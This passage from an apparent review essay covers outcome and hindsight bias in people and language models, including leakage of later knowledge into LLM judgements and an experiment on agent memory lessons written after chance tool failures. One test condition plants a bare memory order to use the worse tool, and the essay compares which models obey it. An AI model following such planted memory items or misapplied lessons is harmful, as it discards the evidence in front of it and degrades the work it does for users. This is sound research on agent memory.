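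Coaches also judge their players by luck. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) examined football shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar. Of these, 2,387 went into the goal and 10,679 bounced away. According to their article in The Conversation, they matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch. The players in the two groups had performed equally well on average, so whether the ball went in was close to random.

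Journalists nevertheless gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. The scorers did not go on to play better, which counts against the explanation that the goal had made them more confident and therefore worth picking. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked, a lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the match result or when the player was not yet established. The finding about less established players fits the coaches' model, in which a result counts for more when there is less earlier evidence.

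Club boards make a similar mistake when they judge managers. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) measured luck by injuries to key players on opposing teams, which make a manager's job easier but don't reflect the manager's ability. In five seasons of the top five European leagues, luck affected which managers clubs dismissed. The effect was greater when a team was further below its preseason target, and bad luck accounted for most of this increase. Jedelhauser and colleagues argue that pressure distracts boards from the relevant information.

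Lefgren and colleagues also cite evidence from outside sport. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that companies reward chief executives for share-price movements the executives don't control. This is weaker evidence of outcome bias than the evidence from football shots, because a company might pay its chief executive more in a boom to match rivals' offers, without thinking the executive has become any better.

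### Competing explanations of the bias

One explanation for outcome bias is that results change how people weigh the reasons for a choice. Experiments 2 and 3 tested this by asking students about the reasons directly, and found only partial support. Students gave more weight to the reasons for surgery when a physician's decision had succeeded, and to the reasons for a gamble when it had won. Their weighting did not clearly change for patients' decisions, diagnostic tests or declined gambles, although the bias appeared in all three. People may not be able to report every change in how they weigh reasons, so the ratings could have missed some of the effect.

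Another possible explanation is that people reasonably infer something that the decision maker knew and they do not. The researchers designed the experiments to exclude this, and the roulette wheel and the ordinary deck of cards leave almost nothing to infer. Participants might still have disbelieved what they were told. Baron and Hershey accept this but say the judgement would be biased anyway, unless the person had a good reason for the disbelief. The coaches' behaviour, like Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, counts against hidden information as a full explanation, because the coaches knew why they had chosen their line-ups.

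Another possible explanation is that people asked to rate the decision assigned blame instead. This is less plausible for Experiments 4 and 5, in which students predicted a physician's competence or decided whether to trust someone with their own winnings. It also doesn't easily explain the results for declined gambles, because the man received $200 whatever the wheel did, so there was no harm to blame him for. The replication found that people assigned more responsibility for successes, which also fits poorly with an explanation based on blame for failures.

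The field studies cannot rule out blame as easily. A board may dismiss an unlucky manager to satisfy angry supporters while privately thinking the manager did well, and a coach may change the line-up after a narrow loss to be seen to act. The extra playing time for lucky scorers is harder to explain as blame, although a coach might see it as a reward for the goal. These studies are better evidence that luck affects important decisions than of what the decision-makers believed.

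Baron and Hershey suggest that people overextend a useful rule. Bad results are usually a sign of bad decisions, and someone who has learned this may keep applying it where the facts of the case make it irrelevant. Some participants justified their ratings with a rule of this kind, and others by treating luck as a lasting trait, but none of the five experiments tested either idea directly.

Hindsight bias could also be involved. Baron and Hershey tried to exclude it by stating the probabilities, such as an 8% risk, so that participants didn't have to estimate them. They may not have excluded it completely. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that participants who read about a failed operation may have thought that other people would have foreseen the failure and chosen differently.

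## Hindsight bias in people and in language models

Outside an experiment, reviewers usually have to estimate a decision's risk themselves, after learning what happened. Hindsight bias can distort their estimate of how likely that result was. A reviewer can then reason correctly from the distorted estimate and still rate the decision unfairly.

Of the two export tools, Ellery had a recorded failure rate of 16% and Zanric had one of 40%. A reviewer who comes to believe, after the error, that Ellery had a 30% chance of failing has exaggerated the risk but should still approve of the call. If the reviewer's estimate passes 40%, calling Ellery looks careless because Zanric seems the better choice. Hindsight bias therefore has to add about 24 percentage points to reverse the verdict on Ellery. If the tools' failure rates were 40% and 45%, five points would be enough.

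Outcome bias and hindsight bias can each occur alone. A reviewer who accepts that an operation carried an 8% risk, but rates the surgeon lower because the patient died, shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. Someone who insists after an earthquake that it was bound to happen that year shows hindsight bias but not outcome bias, because there was no decision to judge.

Good results can look foreseeable too. The review *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* describes clinicians who see the outcome they expected and conclude that their first assessment was correct, when it may have been a lucky guess. Some animals recover without help from the treatment. A rule-learning system could make the same mistake and record a lucky guess as a method.

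### Fischhoff's experiments and later research

Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one of them, 100 people read a short passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. A fifth of them learned nothing about how it ended. Fischhoff split the rest into four groups and told each group that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the passage.

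| Ending | Average estimate from people told no ending | Average estimate from people told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each ending rose by 15 to 23 points when people believed it had happened, although at most one of the four could be true. The ending people believed also changed which facts they thought important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after repeated disasters. People who believed the Gurkhas had won considered this highly relevant, while those who believed the British had won gave it little weight.

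Some of this shift might be reasonable. Hedden argues that people can learn from a result how to read evidence they were unsure about, and few of the participants probably knew much about mountain warfare. But this does not justify the shift in Fischhoff's second experiment, in which he asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates still leaned towards that ending. In a third experiment, people who knew the ending guessed how others who did not know it had answered, and their guesses leaned the same way. Participants did not seem to notice how much the ending had changed their view.

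In a modern replication, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*) had each participant judge the probabilities in two scenarios three times. They compared people's estimates before and after learning the result, and compared the estimates of people who knew the result with those of people who did not. Both comparisons showed hindsight bias.

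The researchers then reversed the usual order, asking people to answer first with the result in mind and then as if they did not know it. People lowered their estimates the second time. This is more encouraging than Fischhoff's second experiment, because it suggests that people can set a result aside to some extent and that part of the bias comes from how they understand the question.

Hindsight bias is one of the better established findings in psychology. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 published articles on it and describes the effect as robust across age groups and cultures. The average effect is moderate, however. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a d of 0.39, which means that the average person who knows a result gives it a higher probability than about 65% of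 people who do not know it.

A bias of this strength would not often reverse a verdict as clear as the one on Ellery. Fischhoff's largest shift, 23 points, would fall just short of reversing it, and his readers had only a description, while anyone reviewing the Ellery call has a count of 240 runs. The bias is much more likely to reverse verdicts on close decisions with poor records.

### Medical reviewers and mock jurors

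Results can influence even professional reviewers. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each of the 21 cases had two versions that described identical care, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

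In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed the injury in a case from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when they changed it from permanent to temporary.

The reviewers were asked about the quality of care, not about what the anaesthetist could have foreseen, so the study cannot separate hindsight bias from outcome bias. A permanent injury might also have been a sign of a mistake that the case description left out. Still, the reviewers were doing something close to their real work as expert assessors, and changing only the injury often changed their verdict.

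Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, came closer to isolating foreseeability. Their participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. One group heard the evidence as a public hearing before any flood, while another heard parallel evidence as a trial after a flood had damaged someone's property. The precaution was worth its cost only if the chance of a flood was above 10%, so the right answer depended on an estimate of that chance.

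At the hearing, 24% of participants wanted the city to take the precaution, while 57% of those at the trial found the city negligent for not having taken it. Trial participants also estimated a higher chance of a flood. A third group received instructions designed to counter hindsight bias, but its verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary trial group.

Sympathy may explain part of the difference, since only the trial had a victim to compensate. The higher probability estimates suggest that sympathy does not explain all of it, although people who wanted to help the owner could have raised their estimates to justify doing so. In either case, a city that followed the hearing's advice would probably have lost at the trial.

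### Language models that know the result

A result can reach a language model through its prompt, as when the model reviews a failed run, or through its training data, if the event was in the news before training ended. This creates two problems. The first is biased judgement, in which the result is openly available to the model and distorts its answer about what was knowable beforehand. The second is leaked information, in which the result or some trace of it reaches a model that is supposed to be working without it. A model with leaked information may reason quite well, but from facts it shouldn't have.

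In an early study of biased judgement, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues repeated eight studies, originally done on people, with four language models: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70b. One of the eight tested how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki, hindsight affected the models much more than it affected people.

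Part of this may come from how researchers measure effects. Almeida and colleagues noted that the models tended to exaggerate human effects partly because their answers varied less. The effect size d is the change in the average answer divided by the standard deviation. If knowing the result moves the average by 0.6 points, d is 0.4 for people whose answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and 1.2 for a model whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. The model would look three times as biased even though its average moved by the same amount.

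All four models are also several generations old. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 newer models. They classed 44% of the claims as expired (a fifth or less of the original effect remained) and another 34% as weakened. Of ten claims about models acting as judges, reviewers or raters, only three persisted or grew stronger. The finding that hindsight effects were larger in models than in people is therefore a reason to test current models, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in any of them.

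*Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that models' judgements shifted when the models saw a patient's complete timeline, including future data. Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the question. A model should use the whole timeline when asked what illness the patient has, but if it is asked what a doctor should have concluded on the second day, a test from the fifth day should not change its answer. If the test does change the answer, the model's judgement is biased, because it had the dates and could have excluded the later test.

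Knowing the result can also help a reviewer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, used a language model to judge decisions that clinical AI systems had made at successive points in 300 cases. They gave the judge the patient's final diagnosis, because it can reveal dangers that everyone missed at the time. They hid the evidence that arrived after each decision, and they added four rules to guard against hindsight:

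- Judge each decision on the evidence available at that point.
- Accept any alternative that a clinician could defend.
- Do not penalise a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Record moderate or severe potential harm only where there is a credible clinical consequence for this patient.

Clinicians rated a sample of the same decisions to calibrate the judge. Their ratings differed most from the judge's on potential harm. But the clinicians also knew the final diagnosis, so comparing their ratings with the judge's cannot reveal a hindsight bias that both share.

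How well such rules work is also uncertain. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) told two models to decide as if they did not know a person's race and gender. The models' answers moved further from those they gave when the information was really missing. Race and gender are not results, but a model told to ignore a result has the same task of answering as if it did not know something. Withholding the result from the reviewer is probably a more reliable way to prevent biased judgement.

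### Later knowledge in the record

Withholding the result does not help if the rest of the file reveals it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) examines this problem in tests of diagnostic AI. These tests usually start from a real hospital record. A language model rewrites the notes as a short case for the AI system to read, and another model, called a simulator, invents results for examinations the hospital never carried out. Whoever wrote the original notes knew the diagnosis, and the simulator usually has access to it too.

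Designers of these tests have worried mainly about the simulator. Zhu and colleagues assembled 27,489 emergency admissions from a US hospital database and measured how strongly laboratory results pointed to the true diagnosis. Telling the simulator the diagnosis made its invented results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. Either way, the invented results were less revealing than the real ones.

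The case text mattered much more. For 1,053 patients, Zhu and colleagues prepared a version of each case limited mostly to what hospital staff knew when the patient arrived, such as the main complaint, vital signs and medical history. Four language models then chose each patient's diagnosis from 50 categories.

| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Information from the time of arrival | 25.4% |
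| Summary written in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The researchers found this gap while exploring the data, so they registered a replication before running it on 1,091 other patients. The summary again helped, by 11.1 percentage points, and the discharge history helped by 18.1. Both groups of patients came from the same hospital, and the four models were small enough for the researchers to run themselves.

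Deleting the names of diseases lowered every score but left the gap unchanged. Other words in the notes also revealed the answer. For instance, a filter that looks only for the diagnosis will miss "melena", a term for black stools, which are a sign of bleeding in the gut.

Some of these clues were probably available at the bedside. A doctor who asked about black stools when the patient arrived would have heard about them, but the database has no notes of those first conversations. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, which could be much smaller. The gap also shrank with a differently worded prompt, to 10.0 points for the summary and 7.1 for the discharge history.

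They also tested six AI agents that could order up to eight examinations before deciding. The agents scored 7.2 points higher on average with the summary and 12.5 points higher with the discharge history, but their ranking hardly changed. A benchmark with this flaw can still help a hospital choose between two systems, but it gives too high an estimate of how well either would do with real patients.

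This is leaked information, because the models could not identify which details were included because of the diagnosis. But the leak can start with the hindsight of a writer who knows the answer and keeps the details that fit it, which makes the case look easier to the next reader than it was. Telling the reader to ignore the outcome cannot correct this. Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from information documented at the time, or at least reporting how well a system does with that information alone.

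### Later knowledge from training

Even a perfect record does not remove knowledge of the outcome from the model itself. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gives an example in which a model is asked whether Kodak's share price rose or fell on 29 July 2020. Given only the company's name and the date, with no financial data, the model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up".

Leaks can be less obvious than this. In *DatedGPT*, Yan and Tang cite a case in which a language model predicted companies' risks for 2020 from the transcripts of their 2019 earnings calls. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of its predictions, although nobody used it in 2019. A reader would catch that word, but the model also mentioned supply chains more often for 2020 than for 2019, which a reader might mistake for good judgement.

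In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) measured this kind of leak in 15 models from seven developers. The test covers the 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026. For each month, a model receives the economic figures as published at the time and writes eight ideas about the market, each with a predicted direction. Jia then calculates how much more often the model predicts a fall in 11 crisis months, from 2008–09, 2020 and 2022, than in the 36 months of three calm years.

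The figures are the same in all four conditions. The prompt has no date in the first, the true date in the second, and a false date five and a half years away in the third. The fourth adds other information that could identify the period. A model that relied only on the figures should give much the same predictions in each condition.

| Model | Effect of adding the true date (points) | Effect of a false date (points) | Undated months placed in the right year |
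|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 41.6 | 30.9 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | 0.8 | 18% |

The second column shows how much the true date widened the gap between crisis and calm months. The third shows how far the models' pessimism followed a false date instead of the real figures. For example, if a calm month is labelled October 2008, an affected model becomes pessimistic about an economy that was doing well. The last column covers months before each model's knowledge cutoff.

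Both effects were clear in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. Neither appeared in the 2024 models where Jia could measure it. Model size does not explain the difference between years, since one of the affected 2026 models uses only about three billion parameters at a time, while Llama 3.1 70B was unaffected. Llama often stated correctly which way the market had moved when asked directly, so a model can contain information about later events without using it in a decision.

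The effect of the true date is not all hindsight. People making decisions in October 2008 knew that banks were failing, and a model that reads the date may be recalling that month's news as well as what followed. Jia acknowledges that the leak need not be a memory of the actual result. The false date is better evidence of a fault, because no decision maker should trust a period's reputation over the figures in front of them.

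The estimates for individual models are also fragile. Jia ran the same Qwen model with its weights stored at three levels of numerical precision. At 8 bits the true date widened the gap by 19.3 points, but at 16 bits it widened the gap by only 5.6 points, which could have been due to chance. The effect of the false date was more stable. In a smaller test on US Treasury yields, Jia also found the effect of the true date in all three models tested, so the effect is not limited to predictions about shares.

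Asking a language model what it knows, or instructing it to answer as of a past date, may not show whether later knowledge is affecting its answers or prevent it from doing so. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports a test of both methods with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In the controlled comparison, GPT-5 answered 76% correctly, when guessing would have scored about 27%. But it claimed to know only 38% of the facts, and it answered correctly on 61% of those it said it did not know. Setting a past date in the prompt removed most of the claims to knowledge but left accuracy unchanged, so the knowledge was still affecting the answers.

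*Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys two better approaches. One removes names and other details so that the model cannot connect a text with anything it learned. The other uses models trained only on text from before the period in question. Removing details is easier, but the model may still recognize the period. As the last column of the table shows, GPT-5.5 could name the year of every undated month before its knowledge cutoff. Training a separate model for each period avoids this problem but costs much more.

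Another, simpler way to test a reviewer is to use decisions whose results came after the model's release, with web search switched off. Otherwise, an outcome-blind review, which withholds the result from the reviewer, may not be blind, because the model's training data or a web search could reveal the result. The same leak inflates performance in back-tests, in which developers try out trading systems on past markets.

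### How a rule-learning system can misread its own past

A model's training data does not include the results of recent runs, such as last night's export. A system that reviews its own recent runs is therefore largely safe from leaks through training data, unless it also learns from old cases that were widely reported. Its main risks are biased judgement, because the record of the run ends with the error, and leaks from notes it wrote after earlier results.

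If the system searches the log for signs that Ellery was about to fail, it will usually find one. At Ellery's normal failure rate, there is an 82% chance of at least one failure in the ten runs before the error, and a model could easily describe this as a pattern of recent trouble. But if failures are independent, 82% of Ellery's successes also follow at least one failure in the previous ten runs. A reviewer who looks only at the failed run cannot discover this. A sign counts as a warning only if it is more common before failures than before successes.

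Useful evidence is also easier to identify once a case is complete. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) had GPT-5.5 diagnose 181 patients by requesting facts about them. In another condition, the model saw the completed case without the diagnosis and chose the most useful facts for a fresh session to read. Diagnoses were correct 33.1% of the time when the model made three requests and 73.5% of the time when it chose three facts from the completed case. Some requests had returned nothing new, but choosing from the completed case still led by about 30 percentage points when both conditions had the same number of facts.

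In 65% of the cases, the model used six requests without obtaining the fact it later ranked as most useful. This suggests how hindsight bias could arise in a review, although it is not itself hindsight bias, because the chosen facts did help. A model that sees the completed case may fault an earlier session for not asking an "obvious" question that the same model usually fails to ask. It might then write a lesson that directs later sessions to start with that question, even for patients to whom it does not apply.

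A model may also fill gaps in a record with details typical of the known outcome. Zhu and colleagues looked at laboratory results that were normal even though patients with that diagnosis usually have abnormal ones. One simulator, given the later history and the diagnosis, replaced 61% of these with the typical abnormal result. Given only the patient's sex and main complaint, it replaced 39%. This comparison was exploratory, and the simulator was meant to invent results. But a model that reconstructs a past run from incomplete notes could similarly make the run look more typical of its outcome.

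Once the system stores its reconstruction, the biased judgement leaks knowledge of the outcome into the next session. If the system writes in its lesson that Ellery "had been showing signs of instability", a later session may read this as an observation made before the error. Several such lessons, each written after a failure, could make an ordinary tool look as though it had been deteriorating for months. The original log would correct this impression if the system kept it and the reviewing model read it.

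Chen and colleagues offer a more careful way to reconstruct a past decision. They divided each hospital record into events, each with a word-for-word quotation and the day the information became available. Where the timing was uncertain, they used the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would give the AI system information too late rather than too early. They also removed the doctors' assessments and plans, which could have pointed to the diagnosis. For the Ellery run, the equivalent would be the log as it stood just before the call, without the lessons the system wrote later.

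## How a chance result becomes a written lesson

When a rule-learning system judges one run unfairly, the harm lasts only if the system writes the judgement into a lesson and a later session follows it. In October 2026, Nakayashiki measured how often this happens after bad luck by testing 11 language models on 256 invented tasks like the choice between Ellery and Zanric.

### How the experiment worked

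The tasks were routine jobs such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Each came with two tools that differed only in how reliable they had been. The log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

For every task, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of an earlier run. In two, an agent read the log and called the better tool because it was more reliable. In the other two, it called the worse tool and gave no reason. One run in each pair succeeded and the other ended in a temporary error. Because the results were scripted, they contained no information about the quality of the decision.

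A model then read one of the runs and wrote a lesson from it, using separate instructions for successes and failures. Nakayashiki copied these instructions from ReasoningBank's published code, with small changes to suit the tasks and to let the lessons name the tools.

Next, a new session of the same model, called the reader, had to name the tool it would call first in the next run. The prompt described this as a new run and not a retry. The reader received the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, which could be:

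- the lesson written from that previous run
- a lesson written from the same decision with the opposite result
- a true but irrelevant note about the task
- a bare order to call the worse tool first on every run

The reader had everything it needed to check a lesson against the evidence, so making a sound choice was probably easier than in practice. Nakayashiki published the tasks, prompts and analysis code before the main run, which left little room to adjust the analysis after seeing the results. The models wrote 33,789 lessons and gave 90,084 valid answers.

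### The effect of a lesson from a chance failure

A simple test would compare how often readers chose the worse tool after a failure and after a success. But readers could see the failure even without a lesson, and might have reacted to that alone. Nakayashiki therefore subtracted the reaction of readers who had only the irrelevant note:

effect of the lesson = (L after failure − L after success) − (N after failure − N after success)

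L is the share of readers who chose the worse tool when they had the lesson from the previous run, and N is the share who did so when they had the irrelevant note. These are the average rates across the 11 models when the previous run had used the better tool:

| Previous run of the better tool | With the lesson (L) | With the irrelevant note (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
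| Succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A failure raised the rate by 11.5 percentage points with the lesson and by 0.3 points with the note. Nakayashiki reports a gap of 11.2 points between these increases, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.7 to 12.6 points.

The failure alone hardly affected the readers. After a failure, readers with the irrelevant note chose the worse tool in only 11 of 2,816 answers, and all 11 came from one model. Readers with the lesson chose it about 30 times as often, even though the lesson gave them no new facts about the tools.

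The lesson had this effect only together with a reported failure. Readers chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time when they saw the same failure lessons after the better tool had succeeded, and 0.4% of the time when they saw a lesson from a success after a failure.

This makes the likely damage smaller than it first appears. Ellery fails about 16 times in a hundred runs. If the lesson diverts an extra 11.2% of the runs that follow a failure, it sends about two runs in a hundred to Zanric, which causes about 0.4 extra failures. A system that called Zanric every time would cause more than 50 times as many extra failures. Even for the most affected model, the lesson would cause only about 1.3 extra failures per hundred runs.

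That estimate assumes that the system returns to Ellery after each diversion, which the experiment did not test. Zanric works 60% of the time, so in the next session the system would often see both a recent success with Zanric and a lesson about Ellery's failure. No reader in the study saw that combination, which seems more likely than most to make the switch permanent.

### When the log does not explain the failure

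The effect was +0.042 in the half of the tasks whose log included the statement that failures were independent, and +0.181 in the other half. About four-fifths of the overall effect therefore came from tasks without the statement.

Only the effect of +0.042 is clearly an error, because without the statement the failure might be a sign of a current fault.

Caution about a fault does not explain the larger effect well. Readers with the irrelevant note knew about the same failure and had the same log, but almost never switched, even in the tasks without the statement. If the failure had been good evidence of a fault, they should have switched too. A better defence of the readers who switched is that they may have assumed the lesson came from experience that the log did not cover.

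The statement also may not account for the whole gap between +0.042 and +0.181. Nakayashiki balanced the two halves by task type, but they contained different tasks, and the study did not test the same task with and without the statement.

### Differences between models

The results vary widely around the average. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show how many percentage points the lesson and the bare order each added to the rate of choosing the worse tool. The last column shows how many of each model's lessons from a chance failure mentioned the worse tool by name.

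| Model | Effect of the lesson | Effect of the bare order | Lessons naming the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 35.2 | 51.4 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 21.0 | 38% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.6 | 23.2 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 54.6 | 26% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 29% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0% |
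| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2% |

The effect was clear in the first six models. The small effects in Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did not pass the stricter of the study's two statistical tests. For Haiku, that result depended on a single answer, which named one tool but gave a reason for choosing the other. The last three models never chose the worse tool in the four conditions used to calculate the effect, but with about 256 answers per condition, a true rate of up to about 1.4% is still plausible.

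Each model read only its own lessons, so a model that showed no effect may have written better lessons or been better at ignoring bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in two-thirds of its failure lessons but never chose it, which is possible because a lesson can mention a tool to advise against it. In one lesson that Nakayashiki prints, Opus wrote that about one run in eight could be expected to fail and recommended staying with the better tool.

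None of Grok 4.7's failure lessons named the worse tool, but later sessions that read them still switched to it. In one lesson, Grok 4.7 called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check" and advised switching at the first infrastructure error. The session that read it then chose a tool that had succeeded in 119 of 180 runs over one that had succeeded in 155. A lesson like this may be worse than one that recommends the wrong tool, because it leads later sessions to discount the evidence that would correct it.

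Kimi K3 never followed the bare order in 1,024 answers, and Grok followed it only four times, but lessons misled both models. A developer who tested these models only with planted orders would have concluded that their memory was safe. The models may have followed the lessons more often because the lessons included reasons, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

### One lesson and what its reader did

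One printed example concerns a backup job with two tools, Ellery and Aldous. Ellery had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and Aldous in 196, and the log included the statement that failures were independent. In the scripted run, the agent chose Ellery, which failed.

Qwen 3.8 Max wrote two memory items from this run. The first, titled "Fall back to the other backup tool when the first backup tool fails", was meant for cases in which a backup fails and the task still allows another action. The model advised trying the other tool in the same run before giving up, especially if failures are independent and the tools cost the same. In the second item, it advised against ending a run until the backup had succeeded or no options remained.

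This is reasonable advice for the middle of a run. If Ellery has failed and the agent cannot retry it, Aldous still has a 54% chance of completing the backup. But the reader was at the start of a new run, when Ellery was available again and had an 85% chance of working.

The reader chose Aldous. Its stated reasons were that Ellery had "just failed" and that the stored guidance was to fall back to the other tool immediately. Its answer also included the fact that failures were independent, which meant Ellery's last failure should not have mattered. When the same model had the irrelevant note, it chose Ellery and cited the success counts as its reason.

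The other two printed lessons that misled their readers also included advice meant for the middle of a run. Nakayashiki selected the examples by fixed rules but did not count how often readers misapplied sound advice or how often the lesson itself was wrong.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common each mistake is in general. It examines 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judge traced 184 of them (52%) to a memory item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases. In 86 others, the agent applied a valid item outside its scope or misused it. In the remaining 28, the agent followed one item when its memory held a better one.

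These were ordinary benchmark failures, not bad luck introduced on purpose, and the judge could work only from the reasoning the agents wrote down. Still, the figures suggest that better lessons would solve only part of the problem, because agents also misapply good ones.

### Lessons from lucky successes

Nakayashiki also made the reverse comparison, using runs in which the agent had called the worse tool. If a lucky success produced a harmful lesson, readers given that lesson should have chosen the worse tool more often. They chose it 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for readers given the irrelevant note. After a failure of the worse tool, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

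The effect is (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.2 points, reported as +0.002 with a confidence interval from −0.001 to +0.005. This is well below 0.10, the limit Nakayashiki set in advance for calling an effect bounded.

Lessons from lucky successes may still be harmful. The calculation measures only how much a lesson's effect depends on the result, so if lessons from successes and failures made readers worse by the same amount, the harm would cancel out. The average also hides some variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks when given the lesson from a lucky success, and in none when given the irrelevant note.

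The design probably made lucky successes less persuasive than they would be elsewhere. Every reader could see in the log that the lucky tool was worse. An advisor that stores only its lessons would not have that evidence. The scripted agent also gave no reason for choosing the worse tool, so the writer had no argument to repeat. Real agents usually explain their choices, and a success can make a poor explanation look convincing.

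*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to place a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training attempts, the success signal arrived while the robot was making a late adjustment to a pen that already appeared to be standing in the holder. The stored lesson included a warning that such an adjustment might not be what caused the success, but it still recommended making one. The robot then succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests. The adjustments may not have caused the failures, but the case shows that a step can remain in a lesson even when the writer has noted that it might not have caused the success.

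### From one lesson to a working system

Nakayashiki tested one lesson, read once, on artificial tasks with two options. A working system may store hundreds of lessons and retrieve several at a time. Later lessons from successful runs might outweigh a lesson from an unlucky run, or repeated failures might produce several lessons with the same bad advice. Nakayashiki also did not estimate how often real agents face a choice like the one in these tasks.

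It is also unclear which part of the lesson caused the effect. Readers given the failure lesson learned of the failure twice, from the report of the previous run and from the lesson, and the repetition alone might have made the failure seem more important. An experimenter could separate the effect of repetition from that of the advice by giving some readers a memory item that records the failure without any advice. Nakayashiki names this as the most direct next test.

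Scripted runs may also differ from an agent's own experience. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared the two in tasks where what the agent had learned earlier was out of date. Agents succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves and 58% of the time after researchers scripted it for them. When the script included a step that checked the saved result, agents copied the check and succeeded 88% of the time. A tidy script can therefore make agents look more reliable than they are. In the two-tool experiment, the scripted agent always read the log first and, when it chose well, stated why. A messier run might have given the writer less reason to defend the choice.

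Nakayashiki used Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three unaffected models, for most of the design and analysis. This is unlikely to have changed the scores, because a fixed rule counted the tool named in each answer.

### Instructions that presuppose a fault

Chance failures produced harmful lessons much more often than lucky successes did, perhaps partly because of the instructions. After a failure, ReasoningBank instructs the model to "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed" (a trajectory is the record of a run). The model must then write down lessons or "strategies to prevent the failure in the future", preferably "concrete, actionable recovery procedures".

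These instructions make sense if the agent made a mistake. After a chance failure, nothing was wrong with the agent's choice, and no strategy would have been certain to prevent the failure. But the instructions still require the model to write a procedure, which has to include some action. In a task with two tools, the obvious change is to call the other one.

After a success, the model has to explain why the run worked. If the run used the worse tool, the log contains little evidence to support praising that choice, and the instruction doesn't call for any change. An instruction that depends on the result can therefore push the model towards change after bad luck more strongly than towards repetition after good luck.

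A model given the failure instruction can still use a memory item to defend the original choice, as Opus did. Nakayashiki regards the presupposed fault as a possible explanation. The study did not test it directly, but two altered instructions lowered the worse-tool rate after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5% and 3.1%. The phrase about recovery procedures appears in ReasoningBank's released code but not in the version Ouyang and colleagues printed, so the printed version might have a smaller effect.

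Other systems use similar wording. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), a model reviews a failed attempt at a physics puzzle and must give "the specific kinematic, geometric, or procedural reason it failed". This is reasonable for a physics puzzle, where a failed attempt usually has such a reason, but it would be a poor instruction for reviewing a call to an unreliable server, which can fail by chance.

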